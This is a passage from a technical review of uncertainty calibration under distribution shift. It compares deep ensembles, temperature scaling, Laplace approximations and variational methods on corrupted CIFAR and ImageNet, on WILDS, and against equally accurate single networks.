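On CIFAR-10, the last-layer methods had median ECEs of 0.136 and 0.135, slightly worse than the single network's. Full variational inference did better, with 0.064, but it needed careful initialization and a redesigned network in which only one layer per block was random. Ovadia and colleagues report no ImageNet result for it.

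### Why a constant fitted on clean data falls behind

Temperature scaling works well when the corruption is mild, but gets steadily worse as the corruption becomes more severe. Suppose that a network with two classes gives the class it predicts a raw score 4 points above the other, which corresponds to a confidence of 98%, and that such predictions are right 90% of the time on clean images. Dividing the scores by $T=1.8$ lowers the confidence to 90%, which calibrates these predictions on clean images.

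On blurred images, the same lead of 4 points might be right only 70% of the time. The correct constant would then be 4.7, but there are no labelled blurred images to fit it on, so temperature scaling still divides by 1.8 and its confidence stays at 90%. This is still better than the uncorrected 98%, which fits the table, where temperature scaling beats the uncorrected network on both image datasets but loses to the ensemble on heavily corrupted copies. An ensemble needs no refitting because its confidence falls wherever the blur makes its members disagree.

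A single temperature $T$ is a compromise even on clean data. A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence of all predictions, so it can make the right ones underconfident and still leave the wrong ones overconfident. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, found that the error in a network's confidence varies widely from input to input. They trained a small extra network to choose a $T$ for each input, and they report lower ECE on both clean and corrupted images.

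The 2019 result may not apply to all corrections fitted after training, though researchers still treat it as general. For example, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, cite it for the claim that such methods perform poorly under shift. *TrustMix* (2026) proposes another correction fitted only on clean data and tests it on the most heavily corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The new correction's ECE was the lowest or tied for lowest among the corrections compared, on every dataset and network, but other corrections had better NLL in some settings.

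### Network width and ensemble size

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one member, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training single networks and dropout networks with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer). Under medium and heavy corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals.

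The wide network is a weaker control than it seems, because it had less than half as many weights as the ensemble. Doubling the number of filters roughly quadruples the weights of a convolutional layer, since each filter also has twice as many inputs. The result shows that doubling the width was not enough, but it does not settle the later claim that larger single networks can match ensembles.

Ovadia and colleagues measured the Brier score of ensembles of different sizes on increasingly blurred images. Adding members beyond five brought diminishing returns on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

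The gain in Brier score equals the variance of the members' predictions, which explains this pattern. Let $\sigma^2(x)$ be the variance over all the networks that one training recipe could produce. A seed ensemble has $M$ independent draws from these networks, and their variance around their own average is, in expectation, slightly smaller than $\sigma^2(x)$:

$$\mathbb E[\text{Brier gain}]=\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\sigma^2(x).$$

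Two members therefore achieve half the gain of an infinitely large ensemble, five achieve 80%, ten achieve 90% and fifty achieve 98%. A shift can change $\sigma^2(x)$ but not these fractions, so heavier corruption is no reason to expect a larger gain from a sixth or eleventh member, relative to the gain from the first five.

### Digits, advertisements, text and DNA

Variational inference outperformed ensembles on MNIST when Ovadia and colleagues rotated the handwritten digits or slid them sideways. It was the least accurate method on the clean test set but had the best Brier score by a wide margin under strong shift. It was less confident overall, and its high-confidence predictions were more often right. Both distortions are geometric, and Izmailov and colleagues later found that Bayesian networks cope better with geometric changes than with noise, so the choice of distortions may have favored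 variational inference. The ranking on MNIST did not carry over to the other datasets.

The advertising test used 37 million records from the company Criteo to predict whether a user would click on an ad. To simulate shift, Ovadia and colleagues gave each categorical entry in a record a fixed probability of being replaced by a random value. This roughly imitates categories that appear and vanish over time. The ensemble was the best at ranking clicks above non-clicks and had the best Brier score at most replacement probabilities, but dropout had a better Brier score above 60%.

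The ensemble's ECE was only middling, with a median over the shifted copies of 0.100, against 0.097 for the single network and 0.085 for dropout. Its median NLL was much lower than the single network's, at 0.552 against 0.788. Ovadia and colleagues also calculated reliability, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration, and the ensemble did better on it for most of the range. Reliability squares each gap between confidence and accuracy, while ECE uses the gap's absolute size. A method with many small gaps can therefore score worse on ECE but better on reliability than a method with a few large ones.

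Two of the other methods did badly on the same test. Temperature scaling had a median ECE of 0.113 and a worse Brier score than the uncorrected network. The constant fitted on clean data was probably below 1, which makes predictions more confident, when predictions on the shifted data needed to be less confident. Variational inference failed to train properly. Its Brier score was 0.512 at every quartile, close to what a network would get by always predicting "no click" with certainty, since about a quarter of the records are clicks and each would score 2.

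The text and genomics experiments used unknown-class data, although the paper calls some of it shifted. For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten topics from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and then tested them on posts from the other ten. Only the ensemble's probabilities were consistently more spread out on the unfamiliar topics, so its confident predictions were more often right when the test set mixed familiar and unfamiliar posts. For genomics, the classifiers learned to assign DNA sequences to ten classes of bacteria and were then tested on sequences from 60 others. The ensemble was again best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were right. Both results favour ensembles for flagging unfamiliar inputs but provide little evidence about shifted data.

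### Reruns on other networks

Lakshminarayanan, who helped devise deep ensembles, also co-authored the 2019 benchmark, so tests by other groups are valuable. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* repeated the CIFAR-10 protocol with 18-layer networks, four members and four dropout passes. It tested only the strongest corruption level and ran everything with five random seeds.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted |
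|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.034 | 0.323 | 2.545 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.021 | 0.251 | 2.054 |
| Ensemble of four | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.007 | 0.206 | 1.682 |

The ranking on ECE and NLL agrees with the 2019 result, but the accuracy results are less favorable to ensembles. Corruption lowered the single network's accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the ensemble recovered less than two of them. The paper states that the ensemble had the best accuracy on every benchmark, but dropout was more accurate on corrupted images, by less than the margin of error. The ensemble's ECE also remained high, at 0.206. If the ensemble was overconfident at every level of confidence, as is likely, its average confidence was about 78% while its accuracy was 57.5%.

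These are small networks by recent standards. Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and are usually pretrained on a much larger dataset. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained three of them with different random seeds and averaged their predictions. The ensemble classified 82.2% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.7% for a single network, but its ECE was worse, at 0.03 against 0.01. Temperature scaling reduced the ensemble's ECE to 0.01. The ensemble was almost certainly underconfident, because averaging the predictions raised accuracy but cannot have raised average confidence.

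Such underconfidence can help when image quality falls. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) tested ensembles of four pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet with 15 types of corruption. From the weakest to the strongest corruption, the single network's ECE rose from 4% to 10%, while the ensemble's stayed at about 1–2%. This is the most favourable result for ensembles in any of the recent tests.

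The same paper reports much worse calibration for WideResNets, an older kind of convolutional network, trained from scratch. An ensemble of these networks had an ECE above 16% under corruption, while the paper's own implicit ensemble stayed near 5–6%. This is probably because networks trained from scratch become far more overconfident on corrupted images, and a few members do not disagree enough to offset it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, which corrupts satellite images at three strengths, ensembling helped with some pretrained networks and hurt with others. An ensemble's calibration under corruption thus depends heavily on its member networks, so a result for one type of network is a poor guide to others.

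### From rendered scenes to real streets

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, tested a different shift by training networks only on computer-rendered street scenes and evaluating them on data from real streets. This shift has no graded levels of severity, but it changes textures, lighting and scene layout all at once, as a move to a new city might. They compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout and objected that earlier comparisons had fixed the number of ensemble members and dropout passes. They varied this number, drawing ensembles of up to 32 members from a pool of trained networks and repeating the draws to show how much the results differed.

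One task was to label every pixel of a photograph as road, car, pavement or one of 16 other classes. As members were added, the ensemble went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident, and its ECE fell steeply before levelling off. Dropout improved more slowly with more passes and stayed somewhat overconfident.

The other task was to estimate the distance to every pixel from a photograph and a few laser readings. Each network gives a range of distances rather than class probabilities, so Gustafsson and colleagues checked at 100 levels whether the ranges contained the true distance as often as they should. The 80% ranges, for example, should contain it for 80% of pixels. The ensemble's ranges became more accurate with more members, while dropout's became less accurate with more passes. The ensemble was also consistently better at identifying which pixels had the largest errors,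 though on this measure the two methods improved at a similar rate.

Dropout has more settings to adjust than an ensemble, including where in the network to apply it and how many units to switch off, and Gustafsson and colleagues concede that careful tuning could close the gap on particular tasks. On the labelling task, they gave dropout some help by training each dropout network for 60,000 steps and each ensemble member for 40,000. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage there because most layers of every member started with the same weights from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and only the remaining layers started with random values.

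## Benchmarks with naturally occurring shift

Natural shifts can change several things at once, whereas researchers who corrupt a test set choose what changes. For example, when a wildlife camera is set up in a new forest, the light, vegetation, camera angle and mix of animals all change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts of this sort, and most tests of ensembles under natural shift use some of them.

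### What the WILDS collection contains

WILDS records the source of every example, such as a hospital, a camera or a reviewer. In most of the datasets, the test examples come from sources absent from the training set. In CivilComments, a set of online comments, the demographic groups all appear in training, and a classifier's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The table gives the scores that Koh and colleagues measured for single networks with ordinary training. They are percentages, except PovertyMap's, which is a correlation between predicted and true wealth.

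| Dataset | Task | What the shifted score covers | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment that cells received | New experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict how molecules behave in lab tests | New molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 |
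| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in field photographs | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, worst world region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | New countries, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
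| Py150 | Complete computer code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The size of each drop depends on the comparison. North American wheat may grow more densely than the European wheat in the training set, and dense wheat is harder for any network to count. To separate difficulty from shift, Koh and colleagues trained a second network partly on the test countries and scored both networks on the same images. They could not do this for every dataset. For CivilComments and Amazon, they compared the worst groups with the average, so part of the drop may come from some groups being harder.

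Results under natural shift are likely to differ from those on corrupted images. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that were robust to image corruptions were not robust to a change of dataset, and in which a method that made networks more robust on a standard image set made them less robust on satellite images. Natural shifts can also change how common each class is, for example when a new camera is placed where deer are rare.

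Each of these datasets offers only one or a few shifts at a fixed strength, so researchers can't plot a method's calibration against the strength of a shift such as a move to a new hospital. When several things change at once, it is also unclear which one caused a bad score. The selection of datasets in WILDS favours harmful shifts. Koh and colleagues left out several datasets, including one of driving scenes from different places, because the shift did not noticeably lower performance. Researchers therefore can't use WILDS to estimate how often a real change of setting lowers performance.

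### Ensembles of Bayesian approximations

*Beyond Deep Ensembles*, by Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), compared ensembles with newer Bayesian approximations on six WILDS tasks: PovertyMap, iWildCam, FMoW, RxRx1, CivilComments and Amazon. They name Band and colleagues' 2021 benchmark on detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as the closest earlier study. It tested several Bayesian approximations, singly and in ensembles, on two large image datasets that included shifted data. *Shifts*, by Malinin and colleagues (2021), also collects real shifts across several large tasks, but Seligmann and colleagues consider its competition results weak evidence about general methods because entrants tune their systems heavily to the task.

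Their list of methods includes Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and the last-layer Laplace approximation. It also includes four kinds of variational inference:

- Bayes by Backprop is the standard form.
- Rank-1 variational inference attaches the randomness to a few extra numbers per layer.
- iVON adjusts each weight's spread with information about the loss's curvature.
- Stein variational gradient descent trains several networks together and pushes their weights apart.

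On every task except PovertyMap, the networks started from pretrained weights, and the first three variational methods were applied only to the last layer or layers.

The study's main idea was to ensemble these approximations too. An ensemble of SWAG models, for example, covers a region around each of several solutions, while a plain ensemble has only one point at each. For most tasks, Seligmann and colleagues trained six models per method and formed ensembles of five by leaving out a different model each time. Any two of these ensembles share four members, so the reported error margins for ensembles are probably too narrow.

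They also used a signed version of ECE, which distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence by dropping the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE}=\sum_{j}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_j)-\text{conf}(B_j)\big).$$

The signed ECE omits the absolute value, so the sum over bins reduces to accuracy minus average confidence. A negative value means overconfidence. The signed ECE avoids binning error, but it is zero for a network that is overconfident on half its inputs and equally underconfident on the other half. Such cancellation was rare here, since the ordinary ECE was nearly always close to the magnitude of the signed ECE.

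### Results on images

The table compares a single network with a plain ensemble on shifted data from the five classification tasks. The FMoW figures are for the worst region, and the CivilComments figures are for the worst group. Amazon's accuracy is for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, but its ECE and NLL cover all the new reviewers. Macro F1 is similar to accuracy but counts rare species as much as common ones.

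| Task and score | Score, single | Score, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble | NLL, single | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 0.140 | 0.019 | 1.514 | 1.068 |
| FMoW, accuracy | 31.0% | 34.2% | 0.526 | 0.271 | 5.439 | 3.446 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 8.3% | 12.2% | 0.262 | 0.071 | 7.197 | 5.677 |
| CivilComments, accuracy | 42.0% | 41.9% | 0.353 | 0.349 | 1.455 | 1.416 |
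| Amazon, accuracy | 45.3% | 45.3% | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.815 | 0.800 |

On the three image tasks, the ensemble was better than the single network on every measure. Spreading probability evenly over FMoW's 62 classes would give an NLL of $\log 62\approx4.13$. In FMoW's worst region, the single network's NLL was higher than that and the ensemble's was lower. The same is true on RxRx1, where spreading probability evenly over the 1,139 treatments would give an NLL of 7.04.

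The signed ECE shows where the calibration gain came from. On iWildCam, the single network was right 70.8% of the time with an average confidence of 84.8%, and the ensemble was right 75.2% of the time with an average confidence of 76.7%. About a third of the improvement came from higher accuracy and the rest from lower confidence. On FMoW's worst region, ensembling lowered average confidence from about 84% to 61%, but accuracy was only 34%, so the ensemble was still badly overconfident and its confident predictions about land use there would often be wrong.

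The accuracy gains should be read with some caution because the single networks were not always strong. On iWildCam, the ensemble's macro F1 of 31.2 only matches what Koh and colleagues got from one network, although scores vary enough between runs that chance could explain the gap between the two studies' single networks. The problem is clearer on RxRx1, where Koh and colleagues' single network reached 29.9%, more than twice the accuracy of the ensemble in the table. Seligmann and colleagues attribute their low accuracy to using only three of the six image channels, but Koh and colleagues also used three.

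Ensembling the Bayesian approximations added little beyond this. An ensemble of SWAG models had the best macro F1 on iWildCam, 33.7. On FMoW's worst region, an ensemble of dropout networks reached 35.3%, about one percentage point more than the plain ensemble. On RxRx1, using SWAG models raised ensemble accuracy from 12.2% to 12.6% but made calibration slightly worse, with an ECE of 0.085.

A single Bayesian approximation was much less reliable. Last-layer Laplace reduced the ECE on iWildCam to 0.053, but on FMoW's worst region it lowered accuracy to 21.2% and increased the ECE to 0.590. Stein variational gradient descent, which takes at least as much compute to train as a five-member ensemble, did about as well as a single network on all three tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the force between its networks pushes them away from good pretrained weights. On RxRx1, one version of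 Bayes by Backprop had the best ECE of any method, 0.008, but it classified only 3.1% of the images correctly, and its NLL of 6.681 was a full point worse than the ensemble's.

Averaging also lowered confidence too much in some cases, as the theory predicts when members are already close to calibrated. On iWildCam, single Laplace models were slightly overconfident (signed ECE −0.052), and an ensemble of them was about as underconfident (+0.046). Seligmann and colleagues saw the same tendency across their tasks.

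On PovertyMap, the regression task, overconfidence has a different source. The networks predict a range of wealth values for each satellite image, and the calibration error is the average gap between the ranges' stated and actual coverage. It was 0.382 for a single network, 0.283 for an ensemble and 0.212 for Rank-1 variational inference, the best method. All were overconfident. Seligmann and colleagues had fixed the standard deviation of the noise at 0.1, the value a single network learned in training, but a single network's typical error on new countries was about 0.5. Disagreement among ensemble members widens the ranges, but not enough to make up for the difference. The correlation with true wealth was 0.487 for a single network and 0.520 for an ensemble, a difference well within the margin of error.

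These comparisons omit Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, because its gap between old and new hospitals came mostly from batch normalization. Many image networks use this method to rescale their internal signals with averages saved from the training data. When Seligmann and colleagues used averages from the current batch of test images instead, the gap disappeared. This correction takes much less computation than training an ensemble. They avoided saved averages in all their experiments, so their image networks adjust a little to each test batch, which a deployed system that receives one image at a time cannot do.

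### Closeness to a near-exact posterior

Nobody can compute an exact Bayesian answer for networks of the size used on WILDS, so Seligmann and colleagues measured how Bayesian each method is on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted versions. Izmailov and others had already published Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predictions there for a 20-layer network. The table reports total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

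| Method | Distance, clean images | Distance, strongest corruption | Accuracy, strongest corruption | NLL, strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.172 | 0.390 | 68.9% | 1.494 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.144 | 0.310 | 73.3% | 0.937 |
| Dropout | 0.132 | 0.277 | 62.9% | 1.312 |
| SWAG | 0.130 | 0.277 | 69.6% | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 0.107 | 0.228 | 72.8% | 0.841 |
| Ensemble of iVON models | 0.107 | 0.224 | 65.7% | 0.998 |
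| Near-exact reference | 0 | 0 | 59.2% | 1.225 |

Single SWAG and dropout models came closer to the reference than a plain ensemble did. This goes against Wilson and Izmailov's argument that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than methods that explore one solution. However, their evidence came from a small regression problem, while this comparison uses images.

On badly corrupted images, however, being closer to the reference did not mean being more accurate. The reference was right less often than any other method in the table, as expected given the Bayesian average's trouble with untrained directions in the data. Ensembles of iVON models came closest to it and were almost eight points less accurate than plain ensembles. SWAG ensembles did well on both closeness and accuracy, but they were worse calibrated on clean images, where their ECE was 0.099, all from underconfidence,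 against 0.010 for the plain ensemble. The reference may also be imperfect. Seligmann and colleagues note the criticism that separate runs of the sampler agree poorly.

### The language-model exception

On the two text tasks, the plain ensemble was no more accurate than a single network and hardly better calibrated. For both tasks, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, by continuing training from its published weights on the new task.

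A last-layer version of Bayes by Backprop raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.7% on CivilComments' worst group and from 45.3% to 52.7% for Amazon's 10th-percentile reviewer. Its probabilities were worse, though, with an ECE on Amazon of 0.154 against the single network's 0.067 and an NLL of 0.898 against 0.815. Among single models, SWAG was the best calibrated on CivilComments' worst group, with an ECE of 0.197, and an ensemble of SWAG models reached 0.183. But SWAG was better calibrated there because it was less confident about everything, and over all comments one SWAG model had an ECE of 0.152, against 0.012 for an ordinary network.

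Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because fine-tuning starts every member from the same weights, so all of them end up at the same solution. The results support part of this explanation, because the members barely disagreed. Averaging lowers confidence only where members disagree, and here confidence hardly fell. On Amazon, average confidence was 72.2% for a single network and 71.7% for the ensemble, and the fall was equally small on CivilComments' worst group. Theisen and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuned language networks disagree little relative to their error.

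Starting from the same pretrained weights is a weaker explanation of why the members barely disagreed, because members with a shared start can still diverge. The image networks for iWildCam, FMoW and RxRx1 also began from one pretrained checkpoint, with only the last layer initialized at random, and ensembling them helped a great deal. Even on Amazon, ensembling the variational models, which all began from the same DistilBERT weights, improved the NLL from 0.898 to 0.748.

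Seligmann and colleagues rule out short training because the CivilComments networks took 84,000 training steps, close to the 97,000 for the iWildCam networks. But the learning rate for iWildCam was three times as high, so those networks could move much further from the shared weights. The text networks may not have moved far enough to differ from one another.

Koh and colleagues' results give some support to this. Their single DistilBERT scored 56.0% on CivilComments' worst group and 53.8% on Amazon, better than both the single network and the variational method in Seligmann and colleagues' later study. The variational method therefore seems to have recovered accuracy that an ordinary network can reach, rather than gained a special advantage under shift. It also beat the single network on in-distribution Amazon reviews, by 73.0% to 67.8%. Seligmann and colleagues tested whether too much weight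 decay was holding back the single network. Reducing the decay helped on CivilComments, but the variational method stayed ahead. It is unclear why two studies with nearly the same recipe got such different results from a single network.

There is another reason to expect little from a seed ensemble on CivilComments. Koh and colleagues describe how classifiers trained on biased data learn to treat mentions of certain demographic groups as a sign of toxicity. Ensemble members trained on the same comments are likely to learn the same false association, and averaging cannot remove an error they all make. Giving more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, a far larger gain than any ensemble achieved.

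Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that this exception may be specific to DistilBERT, the only language model they tried, which is much smaller than current ones. The transformer design alone is unlikely to be the cause, since ensembles of pretrained vision transformers did well on corrupted ImageNet images.

### Laplace and temperature scaling on the same data

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, had earlier tested methods that need less compute than ensembles. They fitted a Laplace approximation to the last layer of the WILDS team's released networks for five tasks (Camelyon17, FMoW, CivilComments, Amazon and PovertyMap), and compared it with temperature scaling and with ensembles of those networks. Laplace was much better calibrated than a single network and competitive with both alternatives, especially on the shifted data. They report NLL and calibration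 error for these tasks but not accuracy, and they had only three training runs each for FMoW and Amazon, so the ensembles for those two tasks could only be small.

Their version of Laplace resembles a temperature that varies by input. With two classes, let $\mu(x)$ be the network's raw score for input $x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ the variance of that score under the approximate posterior. The predicted probability is then roughly

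$$p(y=1\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu(x)/T(x)}},\qquad T(x)=\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\sigma^2(x)}.$$

A score of 4 gives a confidence of 98% if the variance is zero, 97% if it is 1 and 86% if it is 10. Temperature scaling would give all three inputs the same confidence. With two classes, dividing by $T(x)$ never changes the predicted class, so this kind of Laplace approximation cannot lose accuracy as Laplace did on FMoW in the later study. With more classes, the change should usually be small.

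Seligmann and colleagues attribute the conflict over FMoW mainly to the released networks, which they did not use. They also drew random weights for the last layer instead of using the formula, which can add noise with only ten draws per prediction. On RxRx1, going from 10 to 100 draws raised Laplace's accuracy from 1.0% to 6.1%. On FMoW, however, even 1,000 draws raised the worst-region accuracy only to 24.3%, so noise does not fully explain the conflict.

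Temperature scaling's good results are harder to reconcile with the corruption benchmarks, where it kept up with ensembles only while the corruption was mild. The WILDS shifts may be mild enough for it to keep up there too. Daxberger and colleagues tested only one strength of shift per task, so they could not find the point at which temperature scaling would start to fail. Seligmann and colleagues did not include temperature scaling, so their study does not show how much of the ensembles' calibration gain on images a single fitted constant could have matched. Roschewitz and colleagues (2025) have since examined such corrections on eight image-classification tasks with natural shifts.

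## Ensembles compared with equally accurate single networks

Ensembles usually do better than their members under shift, but they are also more accurate in-distribution, and a more accurate network of any kind tends to do better under shift. To test whether averaging helps beyond that, researchers compare an ensemble with a single network that is equally accurate in-distribution.

### The accuracy line

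Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a second test set whose makers copied the original collection procedure as closely as they could. People label the two sets about equally well, but all 78 standard networks (those trained without special measures for robustness) were less accurate on the new one. The drop was predictable from accuracy on the original set, because on a plot of new accuracy against old, the networks fell almost exactly on a line, whatever their architecture.

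The line is straight only after a rescaling, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Let $x$ be a network's in-distribution accuracy and $\beta(x)$ the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Then

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from a fit to the standard networks. Effective robustness is the height of a model $f$ above this line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{Acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big).$$

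Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to a given network. A method can improve either effective or relative robustness without improving the other. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a set of video frames, but 50-layer networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same networks without adversarial training.

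An ensemble could instead have relative robustness without effective robustness. Suppose the line predicts 58% accuracy under shift for networks with 76% in-distribution accuracy, and 60% for networks with 78%. Four networks at 76% form an ensemble that scores 78% in-distribution and 60% under shift. Its relative robustness is 2 points, which is a real gain for the user. Its effective robustness is zero, because an ordinary network with 78% in-distribution accuracy would do as well under shift.

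Few of the methods that Taori and colleagues tested were more accurate on natural shifts than expected from their accuracy on the standard test set. The main exception was training on much more data, which gave only about 1 to 2 points more than expected on ImageNetV2-like test sets and sometimes nothing.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, 98.4% on the FMoW satellite images and 88.1% on iWildCam for pretrained networks. In the WILDS results, ensembles beat their members on FMoW and iWildCam, but that comparison can't show whether averaging has a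 special benefit or just moves a model up the line.

The line is an empirical pattern, and it fails under some shifts. On the Camelyon17 tumour slides, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new one. The relation was also much weaker on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. Effective robustness means little in such cases because the line doesn't reliably predict accuracy under shift. The choice of reference networks also matters, because on iWildCam pretrained networks follow a different line from those trained from scratch.

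### Where ensembles fall

Abe and colleagues asked whether ensembles do better on shifted data than single networks that are equally accurate on the original test data. They reused 137 CIFAR-10 networks from Miller and colleagues, covering 32 architectures, and the 78 standard ImageNet networks from Taori and colleagues. They also trained five copies each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and several ImageNet ones, using different random seeds, and formed ensembles from four of the five copies. The shifted test sets were CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2, corrupted images, and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet.

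Ensembles and single networks showed nearly the same relationship between in-distribution and shifted performance. Abe and colleagues fitted separate lines to the two groups for accuracy on CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2, and the coefficients differed by at most 0.01. They also compared NLL and the Brier score, which earlier work on effective robustness had not covered, and found no visible difference. An ensemble had about the same shifted NLL as a single network with the same in-distribution NLL.

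The precision of this result varies with the test set. On ImageNetV2, the fits for accuracy, NLL and Brier score accounted for more than 98% of the variation, so even a small advantage would probably have shown. On CINIC-10, they accounted for 85–90%, and the scatter could hide an advantage of a few tenths of a point. Under the strongest corruptions, even the single networks strayed from the line. Ensembles and single networks still overlapped heavily there, but the points were so widely scattered that this is weak evidence that the two are equal. The 2019 benchmark found the largest benefit from ensembles under strong corruption.

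Mixed ensembles, whose members could differ in architecture and training method, did no better. Abe and colleagues sorted the existing networks into groups of similar in-distribution accuracy and averaged four random networks from each group. These ensembles also fell on the line, as did implicit ensembles built with Monte Carlo dropout or with MIMO, which trains one network to make several predictions at once. The sample of implicit ensembles was small, with six CIFAR-10 models and twelve ImageNet models.

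One plausible reason is that ensemble members can fail together under shift. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) makes this point and replaces the plain average with a combination designed to limit the damage. It reports better results than plain averaging, especially under severe shift. This suggests that plain averaging can be improved on, though beating another way of combining the same members is an easier test than beating a larger network.

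### Why calibration is harder to match

The same test was not possible for expected calibration error (ECE). Among single networks, ECE on in-distribution data was a poor predictor of ECE on shifted data, so there was no trend line to compare ensembles against.

Part of the reason may be that ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Suppose two networks both have an ECE of 0.02, but one is slightly overconfident throughout and the other slightly underconfident throughout. If a shift lowers the accuracy of both by 10 points more than it lowers their confidence, the overconfident network's ECE rises to 0.12 and the underconfident one's to 0.08. Averaging tends to push networks towards underconfidence, so an ensemble could stay better calibrated under shift than a single network with the same in-distribution ECE.

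Abe and colleagues used a squared calibration error instead:

$$\text{rESCE}=\sqrt{\sum_j\frac{|B_j|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_j)-\text{conf}(B_j)\big)^2}.$$

Calibration error here is the square root of the Brier score's reliability term. On CINIC-10, the in-distribution value predicted the shifted value reasonably well, and ensembles did no better than single networks with similar in-distribution values. On ImageNetV2, the networks split by architecture into a group that was well calibrated under shift and a group that was badly calibrated. A single fitted line explained only about 11% of the variation, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence on whether ensembles are better calibrated than matched networks.

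On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had somewhat lower ECE than the single networks' results would suggest, though the two groups mostly overlapped on the other two pairs of test sets. The evidence that a matched single network is as good as an ensemble is therefore strong for accuracy and the proper scoring rules on natural shifts, but weaker for calibration alone.

This also makes it harder to choose a single network. An engineer who chooses one by its accuracy can expect roughly the shifted accuracy that the line predicts, but choosing one by its in-distribution ECE gives no such assurance.

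### One wide network against four ordinary ones

Two models with the same average score could still succeed on different images. Abe and colleagues therefore compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, a common 18-layer design, with one wider network, a WideResNet-18-4. The two were nearly tied:

| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10.1 | Brier, CIFAR-10 | Brier, CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
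| Four ResNet-18s | 94.26% | 86.10% | 0.084 | 0.210 |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.28% | 86.26% | 0.084 | 0.210 |

Across images, the ensemble's improvement in Brier score over a single ResNet-18 correlated with the wide network's improvement, at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The images that benefited from ensembling were largely the ones that benefited from a larger network.

Some of this correlation arises because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18's score, so an image on which that network fails badly leaves room for both alternatives to gain. Abe and colleagues therefore also measured how similar the improvements are between two single networks, or between two ensembles, of about equal performance. Their statistical tests did not detect a difference between these control pairs and the ensemble and wide network pair. This does not prove that no difference exists,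 but the results were the same for a second pair of models on CINIC-10.

The gain from averaging equals the variance $V(x)$ of the members' predictions, apart from small differences due to the choice of starting network. The experiment therefore suggests that the members' disagreement on an image mostly indicates how much a larger network would improve the prediction for that image.

### A theory of the match

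Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of this equivalence for random-feature models. These are simple stand-ins for neural networks, in which a first layer of random units stays fixed and training adjusts only the weights on their outputs:

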